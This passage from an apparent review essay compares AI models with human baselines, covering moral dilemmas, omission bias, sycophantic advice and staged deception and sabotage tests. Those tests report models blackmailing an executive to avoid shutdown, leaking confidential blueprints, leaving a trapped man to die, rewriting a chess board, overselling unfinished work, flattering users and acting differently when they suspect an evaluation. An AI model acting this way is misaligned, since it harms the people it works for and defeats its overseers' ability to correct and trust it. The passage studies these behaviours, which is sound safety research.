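Part of this pattern comes from how Δ is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's answer has a Δ of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. A model could score zero on an evenly split dilemma by answering at random, but then the answer each user got would depend on chance. Someone who asks for advice about a contested question is usually better off hearing that people disagree, and why.

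The models did fall short in their explanations. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2%. A user who relies on a model therefore hears a narrower range of reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in organ allocation, where models resembled people in clear cases but differed sharply from them in contested ones.

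Not every human preference should influence an AI's answer. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares 52 models with people's views on whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The original survey found that people tended to favor the young over the old and those of high status over those of low status. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age, sex or physical condition. Newer versions of the models did not necessarily move closer to people's preferences, which is no reason for concern when those preferences are about things like age or status.

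### A stronger pull toward doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives a clear case of models departing from both human behavior and the norm. It examines two biases. Omission bias, which is common in people, is a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. Yes–no bias is a tendency to give one of those answers whatever the question.

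In the first of four studies, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative American sample answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. They also answered nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. The models favored inaction more than people did, even when acting would help more people, and whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems.

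The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the choice stayed the same. The third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum. Both biases appeared again.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. A researcher who saw only the models' average across the two versions, about 75%, would call them more altruistic than people, though the difference comes entirely from the version that required no action.

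Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. For example, a model might be told that your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. If it answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call?", it has contradicted itself.

The yes–no bias is a fault under any moral theory, because the right thing to do can't depend on which option the question mentions. This is clear without a human baseline, but the human figure is still useful because it shows that the questions weren't too confusing to answer consistently.

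Omission bias is harder to judge. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, think it doesn't matter in itself whether harm comes from acting or not acting. Many other philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On their view, a model with more omission bias than people isn't necessarily worse at moral judgment, though few of them would defend a swing from 50% to 99% on questions about being generous.

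The fourth study looked for the cause. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while its base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, did not. Post-training therefore seems to have produced them, although the comparison covers only one model family and all the models date from 2024. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that having people rate a model's answers isn't enough to catch such problems. This makes sense, because a rater who sees one cautious "no" at a time can't tell that it contradicts another.

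### Advice from models and advice from people

Models that give personal advice also tend to side with the person asking. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the term as protecting a user's self-image too much. They compared eight models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
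| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the asker's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

Cheng's team doesn't treat the human replies to these open-ended questions as correct, but it does treat the highest-rated comment on each post from the Reddit forum as the right answer. In one post, a user had found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the user, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". The models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment did not.

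In a larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts where the verdict had gone against the asker. The models supported the asker's actions 51% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 0%. The baseline is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, and many individuals would have disagreed with it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed posts of this kind to 200 people, who thought the asker was in the wrong only 61.9% of the time. Cheng's team reports that its finding holds against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers, so the models are probably too lenient, but they are not 51 points more lenient than an ordinary person.

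### When a crowd can serve as a norm

A crowd can be a better judge than its members. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether someone behaved badly, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies the first voter instead, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If they vote independently but each has a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they share a prejudice, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

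Reddit voters aren't independent, because they can read other people's judgments before they vote. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes how users write comments and vote for those they agree with until the forum announces a verdict after 18 hours. Voters also hear only the asker's side. This should usually help the asker, so a verdict against the asker is better evidence than one in the asker's favor.

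The usefulness of a crowd's reaction also depends on what the asker wants to know. If she wonders whether her friends will think she was rude, the reaction of a crowd like them is nearly the answer. But a crowd's reaction is only evidence about whether she owes her sister an apology, and the crowd could be wrong.

Cheng's team has another reason to worry about lenient advice, one that relies less on the crowd's judgment. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either supported or challenged them. Those who got support felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher, so users' approval is a poor standard for judging this kind of advice. The harm is uncertain, though, because nobody knows who was at fault in those conflicts, and some participants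 may have had nothing to apologize for.

Even when the crowd's verdict is right, the way it expresses that verdict may not be worth copying. Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite top comments to acknowledge the asker's point of view, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites scored as more sycophantic on common measures of social sycophancy, but participants rated them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the asker would be more likely to listen. Participants who believed the asker was in the wrong preferred the rewrites at least as strongly.

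So some of the gap between 76% and 22% in emotional validation may reflect bluntness on Reddit and similar sites, and not flattery by models. In Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's terms, the verdict is a normative matter, while how to deliver it is a prescriptive one, since advice is of little use to someone who won't take it. (The participants only predicted that askers would listen. Nobody observed whether they did.)

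Isley and colleagues also measured leniency without any human verdict. They gave a model each story twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person, and compared the blame it assigned:

S = (share of stories with more blame in the neutral account) + ½ × (share with equal blame)

If the model blames the user more in the neutral account for 15% of stories, less for 5% and equally for 80%, then its score S is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. A score of 0.5 means no overall tilt toward the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it reached its verdict first and then softened the wording, it scored 0.48.

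*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses another test of consistency, which checks whether a model tells each side of the same conflict that they did nothing wrong when they give their own account. Tests like these avoid the problems with crowds, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass the first test. A model can also fail the second test by correctly clearing both sides of a conflict in which nobody behaved badly.

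### When the norm is the law

Some decisions are governed by a written norm. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) studied GPT models as possible aids for judges, who have to apply the law whether or not most people agree with it. They used 41 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On average, people chose to intervene 52% of the time and the models 64%. Some of the human figures come from neal.fun, a website of browser games, whose visitors may not have taken the choices very seriously.

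The researchers then added an instruction to follow a particular principle. The table shows how often two of the models intervened.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Human dignity forbids trading lives | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against the number of lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

The third model, GPT-3.5, often refused to decide. Without an instruction, it intervened about 54% of the time, almost the same rate as people, but only because the researchers counted its refusals (24% of its answers) as decisions not to intervene.

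The instruction about dignity resembles German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. A German judge would therefore want a model that follows this instruction, as o3-mini did. But following it moved o3-mini's answers further from the human answers than they had been with no instruction. GPT-4 came closest to people under the same instruction but mostly ignored it, so a judge who picked the more human-like model would have picked the one that mostly ignored a principle resembling German law.

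These results seem to conflict with those of Cheung and colleagues, who found models more reluctant to act than people. The most likely explanation is that the dilemmas differ. Most of Engel and colleagues' cases state exactly how many lives intervening would save, while Cheung's team used messier situations. Neither study supports a general claim that models are more or less willing to act than people.

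### The case for following people

The best argument for using human responses as a norm comes from one of Engel and colleagues' dilemmas. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting her organs. Almost everyone says this is wrong, including many who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, though philosophers have argued for decades about which principle separates the two cases. GPT-4 nearly always chose to intervene in both. O3-mini chose to take the organs in every run when told to save as many lives as possible.

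People evidently know something about the surgeon's case that they have trouble putting into words, and a model that imitated them would judge it correctly without a theory. A model that strictly follows one theory will inherit any flaws in that theory. Legitimacy is also a concern. Engel and colleagues argue that elected bodies, not the designers of language models, should decide when the law departs from popular views, and nobody has elected an AI company to choose a moral theory for its users.

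These are good arguments for taking people's moral judgments seriously, but much weaker arguments for copying what people do. We know from what people say that they reject the surgeon's plan. In other cases, their behavior differs from their judgments. In the dictator game, people give much less on average than the equal split they consider most appropriate. The appeal to legitimacy has the same weakness, because democracies make decisions by counting votes, not by observing how people behave. Most drivers exceed the speed limit at times, but legislatures don't treat speeding as a vote to abolish the limit.

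*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly distinguishes four things AI could be aligned with: what people say they intend, the preferences their behavior reveals, their interests, and moral principles. It favors principles, partly because they can also protect those who have no say, such as animals and people not yet born. That leaves the problem of who has the right to choose the principles.

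### Different standards for machines

Even if everyone agreed on how a person should act, people might want a machine to act differently. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this with a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Either a repairman or a robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. People expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more than they expected the repairman to.

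Later results are mixed. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), people have mostly had similar expectations of humans and robots when the death is a side effect, as it is here. But when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, more people think a robot should cause it than think a human should. People also blame humans less than robots, apparently because they can sympathize with someone facing such a choice. But when scarce resources have to be shared out, people are more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness ahead of maximizing the total benefit.

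Chen and Xie repeated the mine train experiment with 1,002 American adults and added two versions that mention the robot's programmers.

| Who is judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval did not differ significantly between the man and the robot. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by about 8 to 13 points compared with describing the robot alone. The evidence is stronger for judgments about what the agent should do than for judgments about what is permissible, where the differences are close to the usual threshold for significance.

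Somebody programs every robot, so the second and third rows describe the same situation. People's judgments changed because the description drew attention to something that was already true. This makes it hard to say which figure a developer should use. The lower figures might reflect more careful thought, since programmers have time to think and the repairman doesn't. Or people might be less comfortable with killing when someone has planned for it.

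### Other places to find a norm

Rational-choice theory is the most precise alternative to human behavior, but it mostly constrains how an agent's choices fit together and not what the agent should want. A perfectly consistent agent can be perfectly selfish. The theory's principles are also open to dispute. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value a person places on an amount, and nothing is worth zero, the first choice implies

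0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million)

and the second implies the reverse. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students arguments for and against the principle that these choices violate, and most of those who had violated it kept to their answers. Reflection doesn't always bring people around to the theory.

The law has more legitimacy, and courts have worked through many hard cases, but it varies by place and time. Engel and colleagues contrast an American decision from 1842, which accepted that extreme danger can justify killing an innocent person, with an English one from 1884, which rejected this defense. The law also leaves most everyday questions open. For example, it doesn't forbid flattering someone who has treated her sister badly.

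Professional duties are part of what people ought to do, and they take account of the adviser's role. A passerby who brings an injured stranger to the hospital has different obligations from the surgeon who treats him. For a model that gives personal advice, a good counselor is arguably a better comparison than a Reddit commenter, and a counselor would often acknowledge a client's feelings before challenging the client's account. But a counselor has training, can lose their license, and can raise a difficult point next week, while a model may have only one conversation.

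A developer's published specification can address the model's actual situation. In its Model Spec, for example, OpenAI tells its models not to change their position just to agree with a user. Isley and colleagues test almost exactly this by comparing first-person and third-person stories, and their test doesn't require knowing what people would have said. Outsiders can also read a specification and object to it, which they can't do with a standard that exists only in the developer's training data. The weakness is that the company being judged also wrote the standard. If a model meets it, the training worked, but the aims may still be bad.

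People who write a specification are also in much the same position as the engineers in Chen and Xie's experiment. If those results carry over, the public may disapprove of a company's written rule even when they would have accepted the same decision from a repairman who had seconds to make it.

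## Human comparisons in tests for deception and sabotage

Almost nobody wants an AI agent to blackmail its operators or secretly sabotage their work, so researchers who test for this don't need data on human behavior to decide which behavior is bad. Human data could still help them tell whether a bad result comes from the model or from the test's design.

In these staged tests, researchers give the model a job, tools such as an email account, and a set of invented documents. The model learns from the documents that its task conflicts with what the people in charge want. For example, they may be planning to replace the model or to give up the goal it was told to pursue. The researchers then check whether the model accepts the decision, objects openly, or does something harmful to get its way.

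### The blackmail scenario

In the best-known test, from 2025, Anthropic had 16 models play "Alex", an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex has instructions to serve American interests, but the company is moving away from that goal. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

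*From 8B to Frontier*, published in 2026, reran the scenario on 22 models. The table compares some of its results with Anthropic's.

| Developer | Tested in 2025 | Blackmail rate | Tested in 2026 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

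GPT-4.1 scored 91% in *From 8B to Frontier*, so a ten-point difference between the two studies may mean little. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

The newer models may be better behaved, but they may also recognize the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed Kyle, but it identified the scenario as a test in its responses. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated.

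A model that passes this test can still fail others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes new staged scenarios, including one where a founder wants help hiding a payment from investors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found serious failures in several recent models, including GPT-5.5. They warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to which model is safest.

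### The parallel with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI deception and sabotage to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas, but they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

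Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Many claims rest on striking anecdotes, and many studies lack control conditions or a clear account of what would count as scheming. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

One of their criticisms is that "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis". A null hypothesis is the unexciting explanation that an experiment tries to rule out. If the null hypothesis is that the model always behaves perfectly, a single slip refutes it, and every model slips sometimes. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as an accident. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just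 be bad moves.

Their example of a tennis player suggests a better null hypothesis. A player who calls a serve out when it was in may be cheating or may have misjudged it. If he is honest, his mistakes should help his opponent about as often as they help him. If at least 19 of his 20 wrong calls help him, honest error is a poor explanation, because it would produce a result that lopsided about once in 50,000 times. This reasoning doesn't require a perfect player or data on how often other players cheat.

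Control conditions can also show what produced a behavior. When Anthropic removed both the shutdown and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed Kyle. When it removed only the conflict over goals, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, but Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86%. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral and pressured versions of tasks across 28 professional scenarios. Its results for nine models show that a model that rarely deceives in the neutral version can still be prone to deception under pressure.

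Another useful control would keep a scenario's structure but change its story. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to shut down may likewise be reacting to contradictory instructions.

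They also warn against inferring motives from a role, since an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. In a related scenario about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the older models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in fiction.

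An article in Lawfare speaks more readily of intentions. Before GPT-4.5 threatened Kyle, its reasoning described his "sensitive personal situation" as the best available leverage. A court would treat the same words from a human extortionist as evidence of intent. The article claims only that the threat of replacement best explains what the models did, not that they have intentions in the full human sense. That explanation may be right, but it leaves open whether a model would do the same outside this story.

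### What human participants would add

Anthropic's controls show that the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals caused the blackmail, but they don't show whether almost anyone would respond similarly. Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the shutdown. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. Anthropic also acknowledges that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged the models to use the affair to stop the shutdown.

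If most people in Alex's position also blackmailed Kyle, the scenario would probably be steering them. A model's blackmail would then be weaker evidence that something is wrong with that model in particular. Let D mean that a model has an unusual readiness to harm people, and B that it blackmails Kyle. By Bayes' rule,

P(D | B) = P(B | D) P(D) / [P(B | D) P(D) + P(B | not D) P(not D)]

Suppose 10% of models have this disposition, and these models blackmail Kyle 90% of the time. If other models do so 5% of the time, a model that blackmails him has a 67% chance of having the disposition. If other models do so 60% of the time, the chance is only 14%.

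A human control group could give a rough idea of whether the unknown figure is closer to 5% or 60%. The estimate would be rough because some people are unusually ready to harm others, and because a harmless model might still react differently from a harmless person. The participants should also take the version of the test without a threat. If many of them blackmailed Kyle there too, they probably weren't taking the task seriously.

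No published study appears to have put people through the blackmail scenario, and Anthropic reports no human comparison group. Experiments on obedience such as Milgram's are close precedents. When Milgram let participants choose the level of shock, only one of 40 gave the strongest, compared with 26 of 40 under orders. The contrast suggests that most of the 26 gave it because of the orders, and that few did so because they enjoyed hurting people. Köbis and colleagues' experiment is closer in design because people and models acted as agents in the same task, but a principal asked them to cheat.

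A human version of the blackmail scenario would need an equivalent of shutdown. Many people would excuse an employee for blackmailing Kyle if he planned to have her killed at 5 p.m., but few would if he planned to replace her with a better-qualified colleague. People would probably blackmail him at very different rates in the two versions, and choosing between them means deciding how much shutdown should matter to a model.

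One of Anthropic's other scenarios would be easier to adapt because a person could play the role without any equivalent of being shut down. Alex again has instructions to serve American interests and the company again changes direction, but this time nobody threatens to replace Alex. An outside company that claims to share Alex's goal asks for confidential blueprints. Each of the 16 models leaked them in some runs, at rates from 4% to 100%. Human participants should have a mock inbox from which they can send the blueprints, since what people say they would do can differ from what they do. They would know that the emails were invented, but newer models often recognize that too.

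### A shared failing is still a failing

Suppose a researcher ran the blackmail study on people and 70% of them blackmailed Kyle. An email agent that did the same would still be blackmailing its company's staff. Similarly, Milgram's results didn't lead people to conclude that giving the shocks was acceptable.

The human result would be more useful for choosing a remedy. Many companies require two signatures on large payments because they don't want to rely on every clerk resisting temptation. If a situation tempts nearly everyone, it makes sense to improve the model and also avoid the situation, for example by not giving an email agent both private information and the power to send messages without approval. If only the model misbehaves, retraining or replacing it becomes more urgent.

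Perfect behavior can therefore be a reasonable target even when it is a poor null hypothesis. A model that blackmails someone in 1% of runs may do so because of randomness in its outputs, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the victim. Even if 5% of people would blackmail someone in the same situation, the model is still not good enough for the job.

A human rate in the staged scenario also wouldn't show how often such misconduct happens in ordinary work. That depends on two factors:

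rate of misconduct = P(situation arises) × P(misconduct, given the situation)

Anthropic remarks that human insider threats are rare, but that rarity depends on both how often people face such a situation and how often they give in when they do. Anthropic's 96% estimates only the second rate, for a model. If one employee in 10,000 faced such a situation in a year and half of those gave in, the yearly rate would be 0.005%. Comparing 96% with that rate would make the model look about 19,000 times worse than people, when the fair comparison is with 50%.

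*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends staged tests by arguing that they are meant to show that a behavior exists and which framings bring it out, not what a model usually does. This defense is fair, but it also means that the rates at which a behavior appears in these tests shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### The comparison with human employees

Some people compare models with ordinary employees instead of participants in an experiment. In the online thread *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Google DeepMind research scientist Rohin Shah likens using AI systems for safety research to hiring people. In both cases, one wants capable workers and must guard against those whose work only looks good.

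Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* forecast, replied by extending the analogy to a worker who comes in ten thousand copies and thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. He wrote that such workers, modeled on Claude, do their jobs well about 98% of the time but seem to knowingly mislead their managers in the other 2%, which he considers high for an employee. He added that they also flatter people, and that they cheat on assignments far more often than regular staff, though he acknowledged that both behaviors seemed to be decreasing. He worries most about handing an organization over to such workers, because a few bad early choices could affect everything that follows.

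Shah answered that Kokotajlo was greatly overestimating typical employees. He wrote that people also fail staged tests, citing Milgram, and that they mislead their managers but are better than AI systems at not getting caught. He said that senior staff often tell their bosses what they want to hear. He agreed that AI systems probably cheat more often, though he was unsure of the human rate and thought that people hold back partly for fear of being caught. He compared being in charge of the fast-working copies to being Google's chief executive, who also can't check everything the staff do. He didn't find the record so far especially reassuring about scheming, because current systems aren't capable enough for their good behavior to be strong evidence.

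Neither of them had measured how often employees cheat, and Shah's point about getting caught shows why that would be difficult. Suppose people cheat on 4% of tasks and their managers notice a quarter of it, so the apparent human rate is 1%. A model that cheats on 2% of tasks and always gets caught would seem twice as bad as people, although it cheats half as often. Experiments don't settle the human rate either, since the share of people who cheated in the reporting tasks described earlier ranged from about 5% to nearly half.

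Another participant in the thread pointed out that the comparison can favor models. An employee adding a feature to a program may be thinking about a promotion or the next job, while Claude's thinking seems to be almost entirely about the feature.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws a harsher comparison. It describes how, on very hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In a human colleague, this would look "pathologically dishonest". These are one user's impressions from unusually difficult work, but the errors mostly make the models look good.

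Redwood Research adds that traits which go together in people may not go together in AI systems. If a colleague lied about finishing his work, we'd be wary of trusting him with money, because we expect dishonesty in one area to carry over to others. The results in *From 8B to Frontier* suggest that such expectations can fail for models. In another of its scenarios, Kyle is trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call for help. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed Kyle in 71% of runs but left him to die in 4%, while Gemma 3 12B blackmailed him in 28% and left him to die in 85%. Most people who would let a man die would also be willing to threaten him. The scenarios used different emails and tools, which may explain some of the difference, but we can't infer a model's character from one bad act as we might a person's.

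### The same fault in every copy

Even if a model and a person misbehaved equally often, the risks could differ, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. On average, 10 of them will fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 3. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have the same 1% chance but always fail together. The average is still 10, but all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

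For anything in between, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32, and perfect correlation raises it to about 99.

If each failure does a little damage independently of the others, a company might even prefer the copies, since most days would pass without any failures. The copies are more dangerous when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital can cope if 10 of its 1,000 scheduling agents stop working, but perhaps not if all of them do. The copies are also more dangerous when deliberate misconduct succeeds only if many agents take part. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argues that if a few companies ran a million copies each of their smartest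 models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

Copies of a model don't always behave the same way. Given the same emails, Claude Opus 3 blackmailed Kyle in 51 of 100 runs. Copies are most likely to fail together when they all meet the same situation and the model nearly always fails in it. That could happen by accident, or because someone has found a message that causes the failure and sends it to every copy. In the blueprint scenario, models leaked documents without proof that the request was genuine.

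People aren't fully independent of one another either. At the American bank Wells Fargo, thousands of employees facing the same sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But they differed in their scruples, and any of them could have reported the others, whereas a copy of an AI model that shares the model's fault may not recognize it as a fault.

The main reply is that copies of a model are easier to test and correct than people. Shah similarly writes that the ways we manage untrustworthy employees could work much better on AI systems. A company can't put one employee through hundreds of staged temptations without the employee noticing, and the results would reveal little about the next employee. But it can test a model in 300 different situations before using it. If the model would fail in 1% of situations like these, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. When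 a developer fixes a fault in the model, every new copy has the fix.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will later face and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. Running one scenario 300 times doesn't help much. If the model fails in 1% of situations, researchers who test a single situation chosen at random will miss the problem 99% of the time, however often they repeat it.

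Training to correct misconduct in a test also has to improve behavior outside it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar staged dilemmas, but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, they also trained the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This reduced misconduct in the staged tests as much as training on staged dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better in a broader assessment of its behavior.

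## Choosing, running and reporting a comparison

Much of what a comparison can show depends on choices that researchers make before they collect any data. Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide small claims but worries that it will pay too many doubtful ones. (The insurer and its figures are invented.)

### Deciding what to compare

The insurer should first write down its question. "Is the model too lenient?" could mean more lenient than the staff or more lenient than the policy allows, and only a comparison with the staff requires human data.

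For that comparison, the insurer should test the claims handlers whose work the model would take over. Members of the public would be easier to recruit, but they don't know the policy, and nobody would blame them for paying a fraudster. To find out how good the decisions could be, the insurer should instead test experienced investigators and give them plenty of time. To predict how customers will react to a rejection, it should ask customers. The average person is a suitable comparison mainly when the model stands in for a survey sample or does something people ordinarily do for themselves, such as splitting a restaurant bill.

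The desired result needs a source other than the handlers, who may be too lenient themselves. If senior adjusters study the doubtful claims and conclude that the policy covers 30% of them, the insurer should set 30% as the target before seeing any results, so that nobody can move it toward the model they would like to buy. The insurer should also check individual decisions, because a model that approved 30% could still be approving the wrong claims.

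The insurer should also list the differences in incentives and which way each would push the gap. Handlers, unlike the model, may fear a reprimand for paying a fraudster, which would make them stricter, or have a daily quota, which might make them careless.

Some useful benchmarks don't involve people. Running the previous version of the model on the same claims shows whether an update made the model more lenient. A written specification, such as a rule that a person must review every claim above $500, gives a pass or a fail for each decision. Theory can also provide a numerical benchmark. If paying an invalid claim costs the insurer $400 and rejecting a valid one costs $600 in appeals and lost customers, the insurer minimizes its costs by approving any claim that is more than 40% likely to be valid.

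### Carrying a human study over to models

Even a well-chosen human study has features that a model can't share, such as payment or a natural conversation. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, propose treating this as a translation problem. They match the person in a human study with the underlying model, the participant with an agent that has a role and a memory, the group with a system for exchanging messages, and the procedure with a programmed workflow.

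For every feature of the design, researchers record whether they copied it directly from the human study or had to specify something that study left implicit. For example, students remember a discussion unaided, but researchers have to decide how much of it an agent can look back at. They then give a reason for each choice and vary the ones that might affect the result. This record also guards against "translation hacking", or adjusting such choices until the desired result appears.

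Deck's team tried the method on an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. In the original, 34 groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which income they would get. They could choose to maximize the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. The table shows what the groups chose.

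| Groups | Average with a minimum | Highest lowest income | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 of 34 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 models | 29 of 33 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other American models | 21 of 33 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chinese models | 15 of 33 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 models, in Spanish | 17 of 34 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups favor the same principle as people but agree on it more often. That is true of the Gemini groups in English, but the other American models chose the principle 64% of the time, close to the students' 68%, and the Chinese models chose it 45% of the time. A team that tested only one of these sets of models could have reported more agreement than among people, about the same, or less, depending on the set.

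The record of choices also makes the study easier to criticize. The agents had instructions to behave like college students, so the results partly show how models portray students. The researchers left out the original comprehension test, which they considered redundant for AI agents, so it is harder to notice a model that misunderstood the task.

Two teams can follow the same written record and still run a study differently. HumanStudyProgram, a tool by Liu and colleagues, turns a published study into a program that other teams can rerun. The program keeps the procedure separate from whoever is answering, so in principle people and models could go through the same program. So far the tool runs only models, and researchers who want a matched human sample have to collect it with other software.

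The tool lets a researcher ask a model a question and then keep both the question and the answer out of the model's memory, which is impossible with people. This would help with tests such as the one for impatience, where answering the questions once changed models' later answers.

In a trial, 12 social scientists each used the tool on a study they knew well. It flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details for them to check, between 4 and 15 per study. In one case, the rating scale in a paper's methods section didn't match the one used in the experiment. The trial tested how well researchers could work with the tool, not whether the resulting comparisons are more accurate. But it suggests that published descriptions often leave out details that someone rerunning the study would need.

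### When human data are scarce

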